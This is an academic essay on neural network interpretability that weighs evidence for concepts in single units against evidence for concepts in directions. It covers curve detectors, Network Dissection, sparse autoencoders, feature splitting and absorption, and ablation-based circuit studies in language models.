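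A label that people accept may still describe the unit badly. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained to recognise objects and trained it further to recognise scenes. Of its 256 units, 117 changed their labels. The old and new concepts had similar shapes in 47 of these units, similar textures in 31 and similar colours in 18. One unit began as a detector of white dogs and ended as a detector of waterfalls. Its labels in between included "white" and "crystalline". Perhaps it had responded to a white, rough texture from the start, and "white dog" was only the closest description. We can't be sure, because the further training also changed its weights. But a unit's label does depend on which concepts the researchers have to choose from.

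In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested a unit's label much more thoroughly. They studied curve detectors, units in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Photographs that strongly activated one of these units reliably contained curves at the expected angle. Drawings of curves activated it only near that angle, and straight lines and sharp corners did not activate it strongly. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the unit gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle became active. Images they generated to activate the unit also contained curves.

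They then looked at the unit's connections. The weights from an earlier, simpler curve detector were arranged in a curve, and the units that received its output detected things like circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand to follow the method they thought the network was using, and the result behaved much like the original. They accept that a curve detector might occasionally respond to something else, but these tests are far better evidence than a row of the images that activate the unit most.

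Some units respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images they generated for it contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs or shiny car fronts, so it is not responding to something that cats and cars share. It can be hard to tell a unit like this from one that represents a single broad property. Zhou and colleagues found a unit that was active for both horses and dogs, which might represent four-legged animals, and another that was active for both jets and white ellipsoids, which have much the same shape.

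### How a network builds a car detector and then spreads it out

InceptionV1 has units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Olah and colleagues found that these units connect to a car detector in the next layer, which becomes active when they do. In the layer after that, cars activate several units that also detect dogs.

Window, body and wheel detectors in one layer cause a car detector in the next layer to activate, but they are not parts of it. The arrangement resembles the brain's supposed hierarchy of basic and higher-order representational vehicles, because the car detector represents a whole and the units that feed it represent its parts. But here features combine across layers, which gives us no reason to think that a pattern within one layer gets its content from the units that make it up.

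When the network spreads its response to cars over the dog units, the resulting pattern consists of several units in one layer. The car feature then has units as parts, but what those units represent seems to have little to do with cars. Neither step has both relations that the comparison with the brain requires.

One could try to find semantic composition in the dog units by giving them "either-or" contents. Suppose that one unit responds to beagles, another to poodles and a third to terriers, and that all three also respond to cars. If the units represent "beagle or car", "poodle or car" and "terrier or car", then "car" is the only content that fits when all three are active, so we can work out what the pattern represents from what each unit represents.

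We could assign all three contents from recordings. But as with the unit for odd numbers, these contents may only be labels we have added, unless something in the network responds to "beagle or car" as such. The weights leaving each unit could help settle this, but its activations cannot.

### Neurons in language models

In language models, too, researchers first found units with one clear trigger. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 that examined individual units in recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. Some units tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or the length of a line, though nobody had trained the networks to represent these things separately. These findings show that a unit can have a simple label, but not how many units do, because researchers tend to report the ones they can make sense of.

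Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily such labels can be wrong. They found that the sentences that most strongly activated a single unit in the final layer of BERT, an early transformer, often had an obvious property in common. When they tested the same units on a different collection of text, the top sentences again seemed to share a property, but a different one. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts from different collections as entirely unrelated. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that the units encode something far more complex than any of these labels.

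*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) lists three proposed causes. First, each collection of text has its own peculiarities, so an axis can follow one property in encyclopedia articles and another in novels. Second, sentences with similar activity in BERT tend to have similar meanings. The sentences at the far end of an axis are likely to have similar activity, so they may look alike whichever axis we choose. Third, people sometimes see a pattern where there is none. The second cause could also explain why the random directions of Szegedy and colleagues looked so meaningful.

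These units are coordinates of a whole layer's output, so they are closer to residual-stream coordinates than to MLP neurons. The illusion is a good reason to test every label on a different kind of text, but it doesn't show that MLP neurons are equally hard to label. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 suggesting that the much larger space of MLP neurons gives more interpretable representations without further processing.

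Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for grammatical neurons in a more recent model, Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. They gave it unfinished sentences in which the next word had to be a noun, a verb, an adjective or an adverb, and ranked the neurons in each layer by how much each contributed to the model's prediction. To estimate a neuron's contribution, they raised its value from zero in ten steps and averaged the effect of small changes on the output. From the top 5%, they chose the 100 neurons that appeared most often for each part of speech, then removed those with no significant link to any of the four. A classifier that was told which of these neurons were among the top contributors could reliably predict the next word's part of speech in new sentences.

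That is a more demanding way to choose neurons than looking at top activations, but it doesn't show that any single neuron represents nouns. The classifier used many neurons at once, so the information may have been spread across the group. It also used contribution scores instead of plain activations, and these are calculated from the model's output, so they already depend on the word being classified. The neurons are also slightly unusual. Llama multiplies two numbers where an older MLP would have one, and the researchers used the number that hasn't been through a nonlinear function.

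If units that respond to the same thing appear every time someone trains a network, they are less likely to be an accident of the random starting weights. Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet three times from different starting weights and found about the same number of detectors each time, although the detectors may not have been for the same concepts. Curves are useful for recognising almost anything, so the neurons of two language models may not match as closely.

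### Freiesleben's case against concepts in single units

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben argues that the evidence for human concepts in single units is very weak. He holds that a part of a network represents a concept if it meets two conditions. It must be active for instances of the concept (coactivation), and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions (functional role).

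He thinks the best-known methods do badly even on coactivation. An image generated to activate a unit depends on where the process starts. Three attempts on one unit of InceptionV1 produced what look like cat heads, car fronts and the bodies of bees, and he asks how we can be sure the unit has any meaning. This is a fair objection to relying on generated images, but it applies less to Olah and colleagues, who also used photographs and weights.

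He also finds the scores in Network Dissection unimpressive. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues show ten example units from one layer of a ResNet, a deeper image classifier, with scores between 0.087 and 0.293. The threshold for a detector is only 0.04. If the highlighted and labelled areas are the same size, a score of 0.04 means about 8% of each overlaps the other.

These scores are low partly because the method always highlights 0.5% of locations. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, a unit that never highlighted a wrong location would still score only 0.1. Two areas that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025 on average if placed at random, so the threshold is 16 times the chance level. With 1,197 concepts to choose from, some units will pass by luck, but so will some rotated axes, and far fewer of those passed. The scores are high enough to show that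 many units favour a concept, but much too low to show that they respond only to that concept.

Freiesleben points out that as many as 37 units in ResNet can have the label "airplane", and that removing a single unit usually has little effect on a network's accuracy. He infers that removing all 37 would probably make little difference, and takes this as evidence that they do not represent airplanes. But if 37 units carry the same content, we should expect the network to manage without one of them. Only an experiment could show what happens without all 37.

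His demand for a functional role is harder to meet, because no recording can show that a unit has one. If someone set all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero, its activation on every input would stay the same, and its label would still pass every test it had passed before, but the unit would no longer affect anything the network did. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about automatic labels, which can predict when something will be active without confirming that it has a causal role.

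The same limit applies to claims that a unit represents several concepts. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activity affects the model's behaviour concerning both. A neuron that responds strongly to both cats and cars does not meet that definition if later layers always cancel its response to cars.

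## Studies that extract features from activity

Researchers can use a statistical method to choose directions in a network's activity and then label those directions, rather than labeling single units, which are the network's own axes. Since 2023 the usual method has been the sparse autoencoder, whose learned elements are called latents. A latent is only a candidate for a feature of the model, because the autoencoder is a separate network with its own training and quirks.

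### How a sparse autoencoder works

An encoder turns a vector of unit activations, x, into a longer list of numbers, one for each latent:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + a_i)

A decoder then tries to rebuild x from that list:

x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_m(x) d_m

Here b is a bias that is the same for every input, e_i is the set of weights that reads latent i from the activity, and a_i acts as its threshold. The direction d_i, which has length 1, is what the latent contributes to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these to make the following as small as possible, averaged over many activation vectors:

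loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_m(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity with weight λ, which encourages the autoencoder to reconstruct each vector from a few latents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses this version of the loss.

Suppose a layer has two MLP neurons, the bias is (0.5, 0.5) and the activity is (1.7, 2.1). Subtracting the bias leaves (1.2, 1.6), which is 2 × (0.6, 0.8). One latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild this with an activation of 2. Two latents along the neurons' own axes could also rebuild it, but their activations of 1.2 and 1.6 add up to 2.8, so the penalty would be larger. The penalty therefore favours the slanted direction if activity like this is common, but it would favour the neurons' axes if activity usually lay along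 single neurons. This means the method is not biased against units from the start.

It does have other biases. For example, it tends to make latent activations slightly too low, even when the latents' directions are right. With λ = 0.1, a perfect reconstruction with an activation of 2 has a loss of 0.2, but lowering the activation to 1.95 reduces the loss to 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975.

Each latent also has two vectors, an encoder vector e_i and a decoder vector d_i. The two can differ because the encoder can learn to subtract some of the interference from overlapping directions. A latent's "direction" usually means d_i.

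Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful searches for sparse combinations, partly because these might recover features that the model itself can't use. The encoder they used instead can compute roughly what an MLP layer can.

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its error term is |MLP(x) − T(x)|², where T(x) is the transcoder's output. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, both trained on the same layer of a language model with 410 million parameters. They judged the latents without knowing which were which, and saw an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

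A transcoder's latents write to the MLP output coordinates and bypass the MLP neurons. If a transcoder closely approximates an MLP block's output, someone can describe what the block does in readable terms without mentioning its neurons. That makes the neurons less necessary to the explanation, though it would not show that they lack content.

### How many units a direction spans

Every direction has a weight on every unit, but most of the weights may be tiny. The participation ratio measures how many units a direction effectively spans:

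PR = (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_n²)² / (w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + … + w_n⁴)

For weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 0.41 + 0.13 = 0.54, so the direction spans about 1.85 units. A direction along a single unit scores 1, and one with equal weights on n units scores n. The direction (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) from the three-unit example scores 2.45. A random direction typically scores about a third of the number of units, or about 171 for a layer of 512.

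Dunefsky and colleagues describe the directions that sparse autoencoders find as typically combinations of very many neurons. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script in a layer of 512 MLP neurons, and report that its direction has 27 weights of at least 0.1 in size. A random direction in the same layer would have about 12. The count of 27 barely constrains the participation ratio, which would be about 1.8 if one neuron had nearly all of the remaining length and about 260 if the remainder were spread evenly.

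The ratio also depends on choices that don't affect the model's output. If we doubled the second neuron's output in the example and halved its outgoing weights, the direction's weights would become 0.8 and 1.2, and the ratio would fall from 1.85 to 1.74. In the residual stream, rotating the axes could give the same direction any ratio between 1 and the number of dimensions, so the ratio means little there.

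Even for MLP neurons, the ratio only concerns what a direction is made of. A direction that spans 100 neurons might span neurons that each respond to Arabic, or neurons that respond to all sorts of other things. We have to look at what those neurons respond to in order to find out whether the direction's content comes from theirs.

### What the latents in language models respond to

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models in which each neuron represented only one thing. They forced the activity to be so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to more than one thing.

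They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to the first situation, the model gets that word right and otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average loss, which is lower for better predictions, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two situations, the model always guesses between two words and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so mixing situations gives better predictions. The model has no pattern over several neurons, so if anything in it represents the situation, the single neuron does, and its content is "first or second".

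They therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of the 512 MLP neurons in an ordinary one-layer transformer. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents and were trained on 8 billion activation vectors. Most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096 latents.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active. That share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. The latent is inactive on some Arabic, including five examples of the prefix meaning "the", but a different latent for Arabic script is active in exactly those places.

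Individual neurons respond much less specifically to Arabic than the latent does. Bricken and colleagues searched each neuron's top 20 examples and found only one neuron with any Arabic, in a single example. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The three largest weights in the latent's direction are all negative, so the pattern for Arabic consists partly of certain neurons being less active than they would otherwise be. For another latent, which responds to DNA sequences, the neuron with the highest weight has no DNA in its top examples.

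In motor cortex, a less active neuron also contributes to what the population represents, but it does so through the direction of movement it prefers. Nothing comparable is known about the neurons in the Arabic pattern. Someone who had only their labels would be unlikely to work out that the pattern represents Arabic script.

This is some of the most direct evidence against semantic composition from units, but it has limits. Some of the neurons must be at least slightly more or less active for Arabic, since the latent's activity is calculated from theirs. Labels based on a neuron's top examples are crude, and its full "either-or" content might include Arabic among the examples that activate it less strongly. Finally, Bricken and colleagues chose these latents because their contents were easy to check by looking at the characters.

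In a broader comparison, one of the researchers scored 412 samples from 162 randomly chosen latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered both weak and strong activations. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning he could not even guess what they responded to. The median for latents was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. They also had a language model write explanations and use them to predict which next words each latent or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

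In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released that year. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

One latent responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responds to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, and to other mistakes such as dividing by zero. It does not respond to the same misspelling in English prose, so it seems to represent errors in code rather than typos.

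Templeton and colleagues compared the latents with the MLP neurons in all earlier layers, whose outputs are added to the residual stream, because the stream's own coordinates have no special status in theory. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so no single neuron could account for more than 9% of the latent's variance. The latents did not correlate strongly with single residual-stream coordinates either.

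This shows that the latents weren't just copies of individual neurons, but they could still be combinations of neurons. For example, a hundred neurons that were uncorrelated with one another and each had a correlation of 0.1 with a latent would together determine it completely, because 100 × 0.1² = 1.

### Can people tell the difference?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested the comparison with participants who had no stake in the result. They took 80 units from 43 layers of a ResNet50, an image classifier. For each unit, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and broke down the layer's activity on those images into ten directions, using a form of matrix factorisation that does not allow negative weights instead of a sparse autoencoder. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

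Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction, and nine that hardly activated it. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. The researchers recruited 560 people over three experiments and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks.

| Experiment | Correct for single units | Correct for directions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 78.8% | 83.5% |
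| Categories of images matched where possible | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Images generated for the unit or direction added | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The second experiment was meant to stop people from choosing an image just because it showed the right kind of animal. The difference was statistically significant in all three experiments and larger in deeper layers.

People also did well with single units, given that guessing would score 50%. In the language model, by contrast, the median neuron scored 0. Image classifiers may have clearer units, but the tasks also differed, because these participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and did not have to put anything into words. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, how visually alike the images were, is only a rough proxy for whether people understood what the images had in common.

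They also found that removing a direction's activity usually lowered the network's output scores more than removing a single unit's activity. This is to be expected because a direction over many units can account for much more of the layer's activity than one unit can, so removing it lowers the scores more whether or not the direction represents anything.

### Finding the same latents again

Mace thinks researchers must be able to find a vehicle again before we treat it as real, so if latents are vehicles in the model, they should meet this condition. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from different random starting weights, then trained a new autoencoder on it. For each latent in the first model, they found the latent in the second whose activations correlated with it most strongly over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72 for latents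 and 0.46 for MLP neurons matched in the same way.

Latents are therefore easier to find again than neurons. But half of the latents had no match better than the median of 0.72, and Barez and colleagues list instability across random starts among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. If two autoencoders extract different latents from the same model, the difference can't come from the model, since its weights are identical in both cases.

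How well two latents match also depends on whether researchers compare their activations or their effects on the scores for possible next tokens. The activations of the two models' Arabic latents have a correlation of 0.91, but their effects have a correlation of only 0.23. In another pair, which responds to an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, the activations have a correlation of 0.98, but the effects are negatively correlated.

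Bricken and colleagues attribute this to interference among tokens that had almost no chance of coming next. Both latents in the *PLOS ONE* pair strongly raise the score of the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and their effects on other tokens hardly matter. When the researchers counted only the tokens that actually came next, latents with similar activations also had similar effects. This correction seems reasonable, but it uses the latents' supposed function to decide which of their effects count.

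### Latents that split, absorb and combine

Researchers choose how many latents an autoencoder has, and the features they find depend on that number. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096, they found three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that decodes to ordinary text. With 16,384, they found many more. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes something similar with apostrophes, where one latent responds to those in words like "don't" and another to those in "I'll" and "they'll".

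This is called feature splitting. On Bricken and colleagues' hopeful interpretation, the model has a definite set of very specific features, many of them close together, and a small autoencoder merges neighbouring features into one latent. If so, the three base64 latents represent the model's features more accurately than the single one. However, latents do not divide neatly into more specific ones as the autoencoder grows; some split, but others merge.

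Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes two further problems from work by Bussmann and colleagues and by Leask and colleagues. In absorption, an autoencoder learns one latent for the name Lily and another for women's names other than Lily, instead of a general latent for women's names. In what Leask and colleagues call feature composition, a larger autoencoder replaces separate latents for colours and shapes with latents for combinations such as blue squares and red circles.

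The loss explains why both would happen. Suppose the model represents "woman's name" and "Lily" along two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. Two separate latents would have a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the directions could rebuild the same activity with an activation of 1.41. The autoencoder therefore lowers its penalty by giving Lily a combined latent and keeping the general one inactive. The same calculation applies to "blue" and "square".

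The gap at Lily would then come from the autoencoder. Someone who took the latent at face value would conclude that the model represents something very strange, women's names except Lily, even though the model's own direction for women's names was as active for Lily as for any other woman's name.

"Blue square" has the structure that we have been looking for between units and features. Its direction is the sum of the directions for blue and for square, and its content comes from theirs. If the model uses both parts, "blue square" is a higher-order vehicle whose parts are directions. Semantic composition could be common among features even if no feature gets its content from units. However, "blue square" is reducible under the definition by Engels and colleagues.

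Leask and colleagues looked for canonical units, a set of latents that would be complete and could not be broken down further. They compared two autoencoders of different sizes. The smaller one lacked latents that would have improved its reconstructions, and some latents in the larger one could be rebuilt from latents in the smaller one. They concluded that no size of autoencoder gives a canonical set. Grindrod declines to rely on this conclusion because it depends on just two autoencoders.

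Bussmann and colleagues tried to fix the problem with Matryoshka autoencoders, which have to reconstruct the activity several times, first with a small group of latents and then with successively larger groups that contain it. The small group has to be useful by itself, which encourages general latents and reduces both absorption and composition. This doesn't establish that the latents are the model's own set of features, because the designers still choose the number and size of the groups.

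### Random networks and missing activity

An autoencoder might find patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activity. Many of the autoencoder's latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers could make little sense of them.

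So a neat label doesn't show that a model has learned anything. Even a random layer produces much the same activity each time it receives the same token, and an autoencoder can pick that up. The trained model had many latents that were more sophisticated, although the researchers judged the difference by inspection.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a more worrying control. Instead of scrambling the model, they constrained the autoencoder so that its directions barely moved from their random starting points. According to Shi and colleagues, these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. High scores on these evaluations are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions. Trained latents may still improve on random ones, since a better test might distinguish them.

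Autoencoders also leave part of the activity out. Bricken and colleagues measured the cost by replacing the MLP neurons' activity with the reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model's predictions became. They compared this with setting the activity to zero:

recovered = 1 − (increase in loss with the reconstruction) / (increase in loss with zeros)

The autoencoder with 4,096 latents recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activity. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

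Some of the missing activity probably comes from rare features that had no latent, and some is probably missing because the penalty lowers the readings. But some of it might not consist of sparse directions at all, and we can't distinguish these possibilities by the size of the error. A feature that accounts for very little of the variance could still determine what the model does on the few inputs where it is active.

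### Is the method wrong, or the idea?

Defenders of superposition can reply that all of these are failures of the method used to estimate a network's features. Shi and colleagues distinguish latents from features by treating latents as estimates of the features, which are usually unknown.

The pentagon example shows why the distinction is reasonable. That layer has five features because we put five there. An autoencoder with three latents would have to merge some or leave some out, and one with 20 might split them. We could not infer the number of features in the layer from either autoencoder's mistakes. Splitting, absorption and instability therefore do not refute superposition in a large model.

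They do weaken one argument for it. If an autoencoder can split a feature into ten latents, then finding 34 million latents doesn't show that the residual stream carries 34 million features, or even more features than it has dimensions. Anyone who attributes unfavorable results to the autoencoder's flaws also has to consider whether those flaws affect the results they cite as support.

The failures don't support the case for single units either. In direct comparisons, MLP neurons were harder to interpret than latents and harder to match between models. At most, the failures show that we don't yet have the right list of directions, or that we should be listing something other than directions.

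### Features that are circles

A sparse autoencoder is poorly suited to finding a feature like the circle for the days of the week. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing both ways along two axes, could rebuild every day with an average total activation of 1.27. Seven latents, each pointing at one day, would need a total of 1. The penalty on total activation therefore favours seven separate latents.

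A researcher who looked through the list would find seven latents with clear labels, and might conclude that the model has seven features. The labels would be right, but they would leave out the order of the days, which exists only in the angles between the directions. If the model works out what day comes two days after Friday by rotating the activity two-sevenths of the way around the circle, the researcher couldn't see that from any single latent.

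The same thing could happen with curves and curved surfaces. A quantity that changes smoothly can trace a curve through many dimensions, and an autoencoder would cover the curve with a row of latents, each responding to a short stretch. A larger autoencoder would use shorter stretches, which would look like feature splitting even though the model had only one feature. Bricken and colleagues suggest something similar for the word "the". One of their larger autoencoders has over a hundred latents that respond to it in different contexts, and they think such latents might belong to a family with two dimensions, one for the token and one for the context.

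A circle also weakens the idea that features have a fixed list of parts, because we can describe it using any two perpendicular axes in its plane.

### Are word meanings made of latents?

Grindrod asks a related question about word vectors. He and his colleagues had argued that language models fit holism about meaning, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The more of a word's nearest neighbours two models share, the more similarly they represent it, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions.

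Latents suggest a rival view, on which a word's meaning is composed of more basic meanings. The vector for "king" might be the sum of latents for being royal, male and a leader. Grindrod argues that the autoencoder doesn't prove this view by adding latents together to rebuild the vector. In Grindrod's analogy, we could print words on paper, cut the sheets into strips and reuse the same strips to rebuild many different words, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. The distinction between constitution and semantic composition therefore applies to latents and words as well as to units and features.

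He then examines individual latents. Only four latents from Bricken and colleagues' model are noticeably active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, an example he chose because it was unusually tidy. The four respond roughly to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that predict "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. Even in this example, the first latent supplies nearly all of the meaning, and it represents "grow" without breaking it into simpler meanings. A random sample of 25 latents from another model includes ones for salt, roofs, air conditioning and sports injuries, which do not look like basic components of other meanings.

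He also draws on a problem that Fodor raised for definitions. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, we should be able to remove "coloured" and say what is left. But whatever is left already seems to guarantee that the thing is coloured.

Grindrod concludes that latents are not more basic than words. He would add them to the same network of similarities as further items with their own meanings. The latents must then be countable, although there are infinitely many directions between any two. He thinks nothing meaningful lies halfway between salt and air conditioning, so the network can still consist of separate items. He accepts that a few meanings are continuous, such as how tall someone has to be to count as "tall". A feature that formed a circle of colours would be a harder case, because every point on it could stand for a slightly different shade.

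A proponent of composition could make the estimator reply here too. The latents may be too specific because the penalty rewards specific latents, and the model might still have more basic directions that the autoencoders combined. Grindrod's samples can't rule this out, but they don't yet provide evidence for it.

The two views are also closer than they look. Suppose that "king" is the sum of directions for royal and male, "queen" is the sum of directions for royal and female, and all three directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The cosine of the angle between the two words' vectors is then 0.5, only because both contain "royal". Similarity between words would follow from their composition, and the two views would still disagree about whether composition explains similarity or similarity explains composition.

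Single units matter little on either view. A holist cares about the distances between words, which don't depend on the choice of axes. On the rival view, the basic meanings belong to directions.

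## Experiments that change activity or retrain the network

An accurate label for a unit or a latent doesn't show that the network uses it, so researchers change some of the network's activity partway through a computation and see what happens to the output. Others have trained new networks under constraints meant to make each unit represent only one thing.

### Ablation, steering and two scores for a circuit

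The two main versions of ablation, zero ablation and mean ablation, can give different results. Suppose an MLP neuron's activation is always between 2.8 and 3.2, and is slightly higher after plural subjects. Setting it to zero removes this small difference, but it also removes a nearly constant 3 that later layers normally receive, and that alone might change the output. Setting it to its mean removes only the difference. But mean ablation can give a neuron a value it never normally takes. For example, a neuron that is at 10 on a tenth of inputs and at 0 on the rest has a mean of 1.

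Steering changes the strength of some activity without necessarily removing it. To steer units, researchers multiply their activations by a number α:

h_i → α h_i

An α of 0 is the same as zero ablation, an α of 2 doubles the activation, and a negative α reverses its sign. To steer with a direction d, researchers add a multiple of it to the activity, h → h + c d.

Circuit tracing uses changes like these to find the set of components that produces a behaviour, along with the connections between them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, judge a circuit C by two scores:

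Faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness(C) = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures the behaviour, averaged over many inputs. For the unfinished sentence "The parents", m is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every candidate component mean-ablated. To compute m(C), the researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and to compute m(C̄), they ablate the circuit and keep everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

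Suppose the whole model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one, and the gap falls to 1 point when everything is ablated. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives a gap of 1.4, the completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

The second score, completeness, shows when a circuit leaves out a backup. If two neurons do the same job and either is enough, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, because the model does just as well without that circuit.

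### Two hundred neurons for agreement

Arora and colleagues, from the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, used these scores to test the common belief that single neurons are a poor basis for circuits. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of unfinished sentence. Some were simple, such as "The parents", while others put a distracting noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence was paired with one that needed the other verb form. For each kind, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 others to test it.

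With so many neurons to choose from, they couldn't ablate every one separately. They estimated each neuron's effect instead:

attribution = (difference in activation between the two sentences) × (slope)

The slope is how fast m changes as the activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 3 for the plural sentence and 1 for the singular one, and the slope is 0.5, its attribution is 1. The researchers ranked the candidates by attribution and took the highest ones as the circuit.

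Their first finding was that circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP output coordinates. Earlier comparisons, which found that circuits made of units were much larger than circuits made of latents, had used output coordinates as the units. Arora and colleagues suspect that MLP neurons do better because they have a privileged basis. Output coordinates would also do badly if the relevant content is in a few neurons, because each active neuron adds a whole column of weights to the block's output. A circuit can include that effect with one MLP neuron but might need thousands of output coordinates to do the same.

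MLP neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than sparse autoencoder latents because of how the researchers estimated the slope. The slope can change as the activation moves between its two values, so the usual method, integrated gradients, averages it over several steps (ten in this case). Arora and colleagues replaced this method with RelP, which holds parts of the network's nonlinear operations at their values on the current input. The remaining computation is linear, so a single calculation gives every neuron's attribution. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap with the autoencoders closed.

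RelP simplifies the model only when choosing the neurons. The researchers tested the chosen neurons in the original model, so a bad estimate would have led to a worse circuit rather than a falsely good score. The results also don't depend entirely on matched pairs, since MLP neurons still gave much smaller circuits than the other kinds of unit when the researchers chose them using only one sentence from each pair.

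The circuit is less simple once we include its connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Why a small circuit can have mixed neurons

Two hundred neurons is a tiny share of the model's 458,752, so the information about number can't be spread evenly over all of them. But the experiment can't show that each of these neurons represents only information about number, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in number.

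Suppose one neuron responds to both plural subjects and legal language. Neither "The parents" nor "The parent" is legal language, so the neuron's response to legal language never appears, and its attribution is the same as if it responded only to plurals. Mean ablation wouldn't reveal the response to legal language either if the researchers measured only the verb.

Even if each task uses only a small circuit, tasks can share neurons extensively, which would make the neurons polysemantic. If the model used 200 neurons for each of 10,000 abilities like this one, there would be two million assignments of neurons to abilities, and each neuron would serve more than four abilities on average.

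Some researchers think this kind of sharing is less common than it looks. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued that people had often misread neurons as polysemantic. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one example, a neuron in an image classifier that responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to dobermanns' faces or snails' shells. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning.

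In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes a higher estimate from the same essay, that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Thezvi warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% figure. The poles are apparently the positive and negative halves of a neuron's activation range. In many recent models, including Llama, a neuron's activation can be negative. If the two halves have separate functions, the neuron is easier to interpret but is not a basic vehicle of representation.

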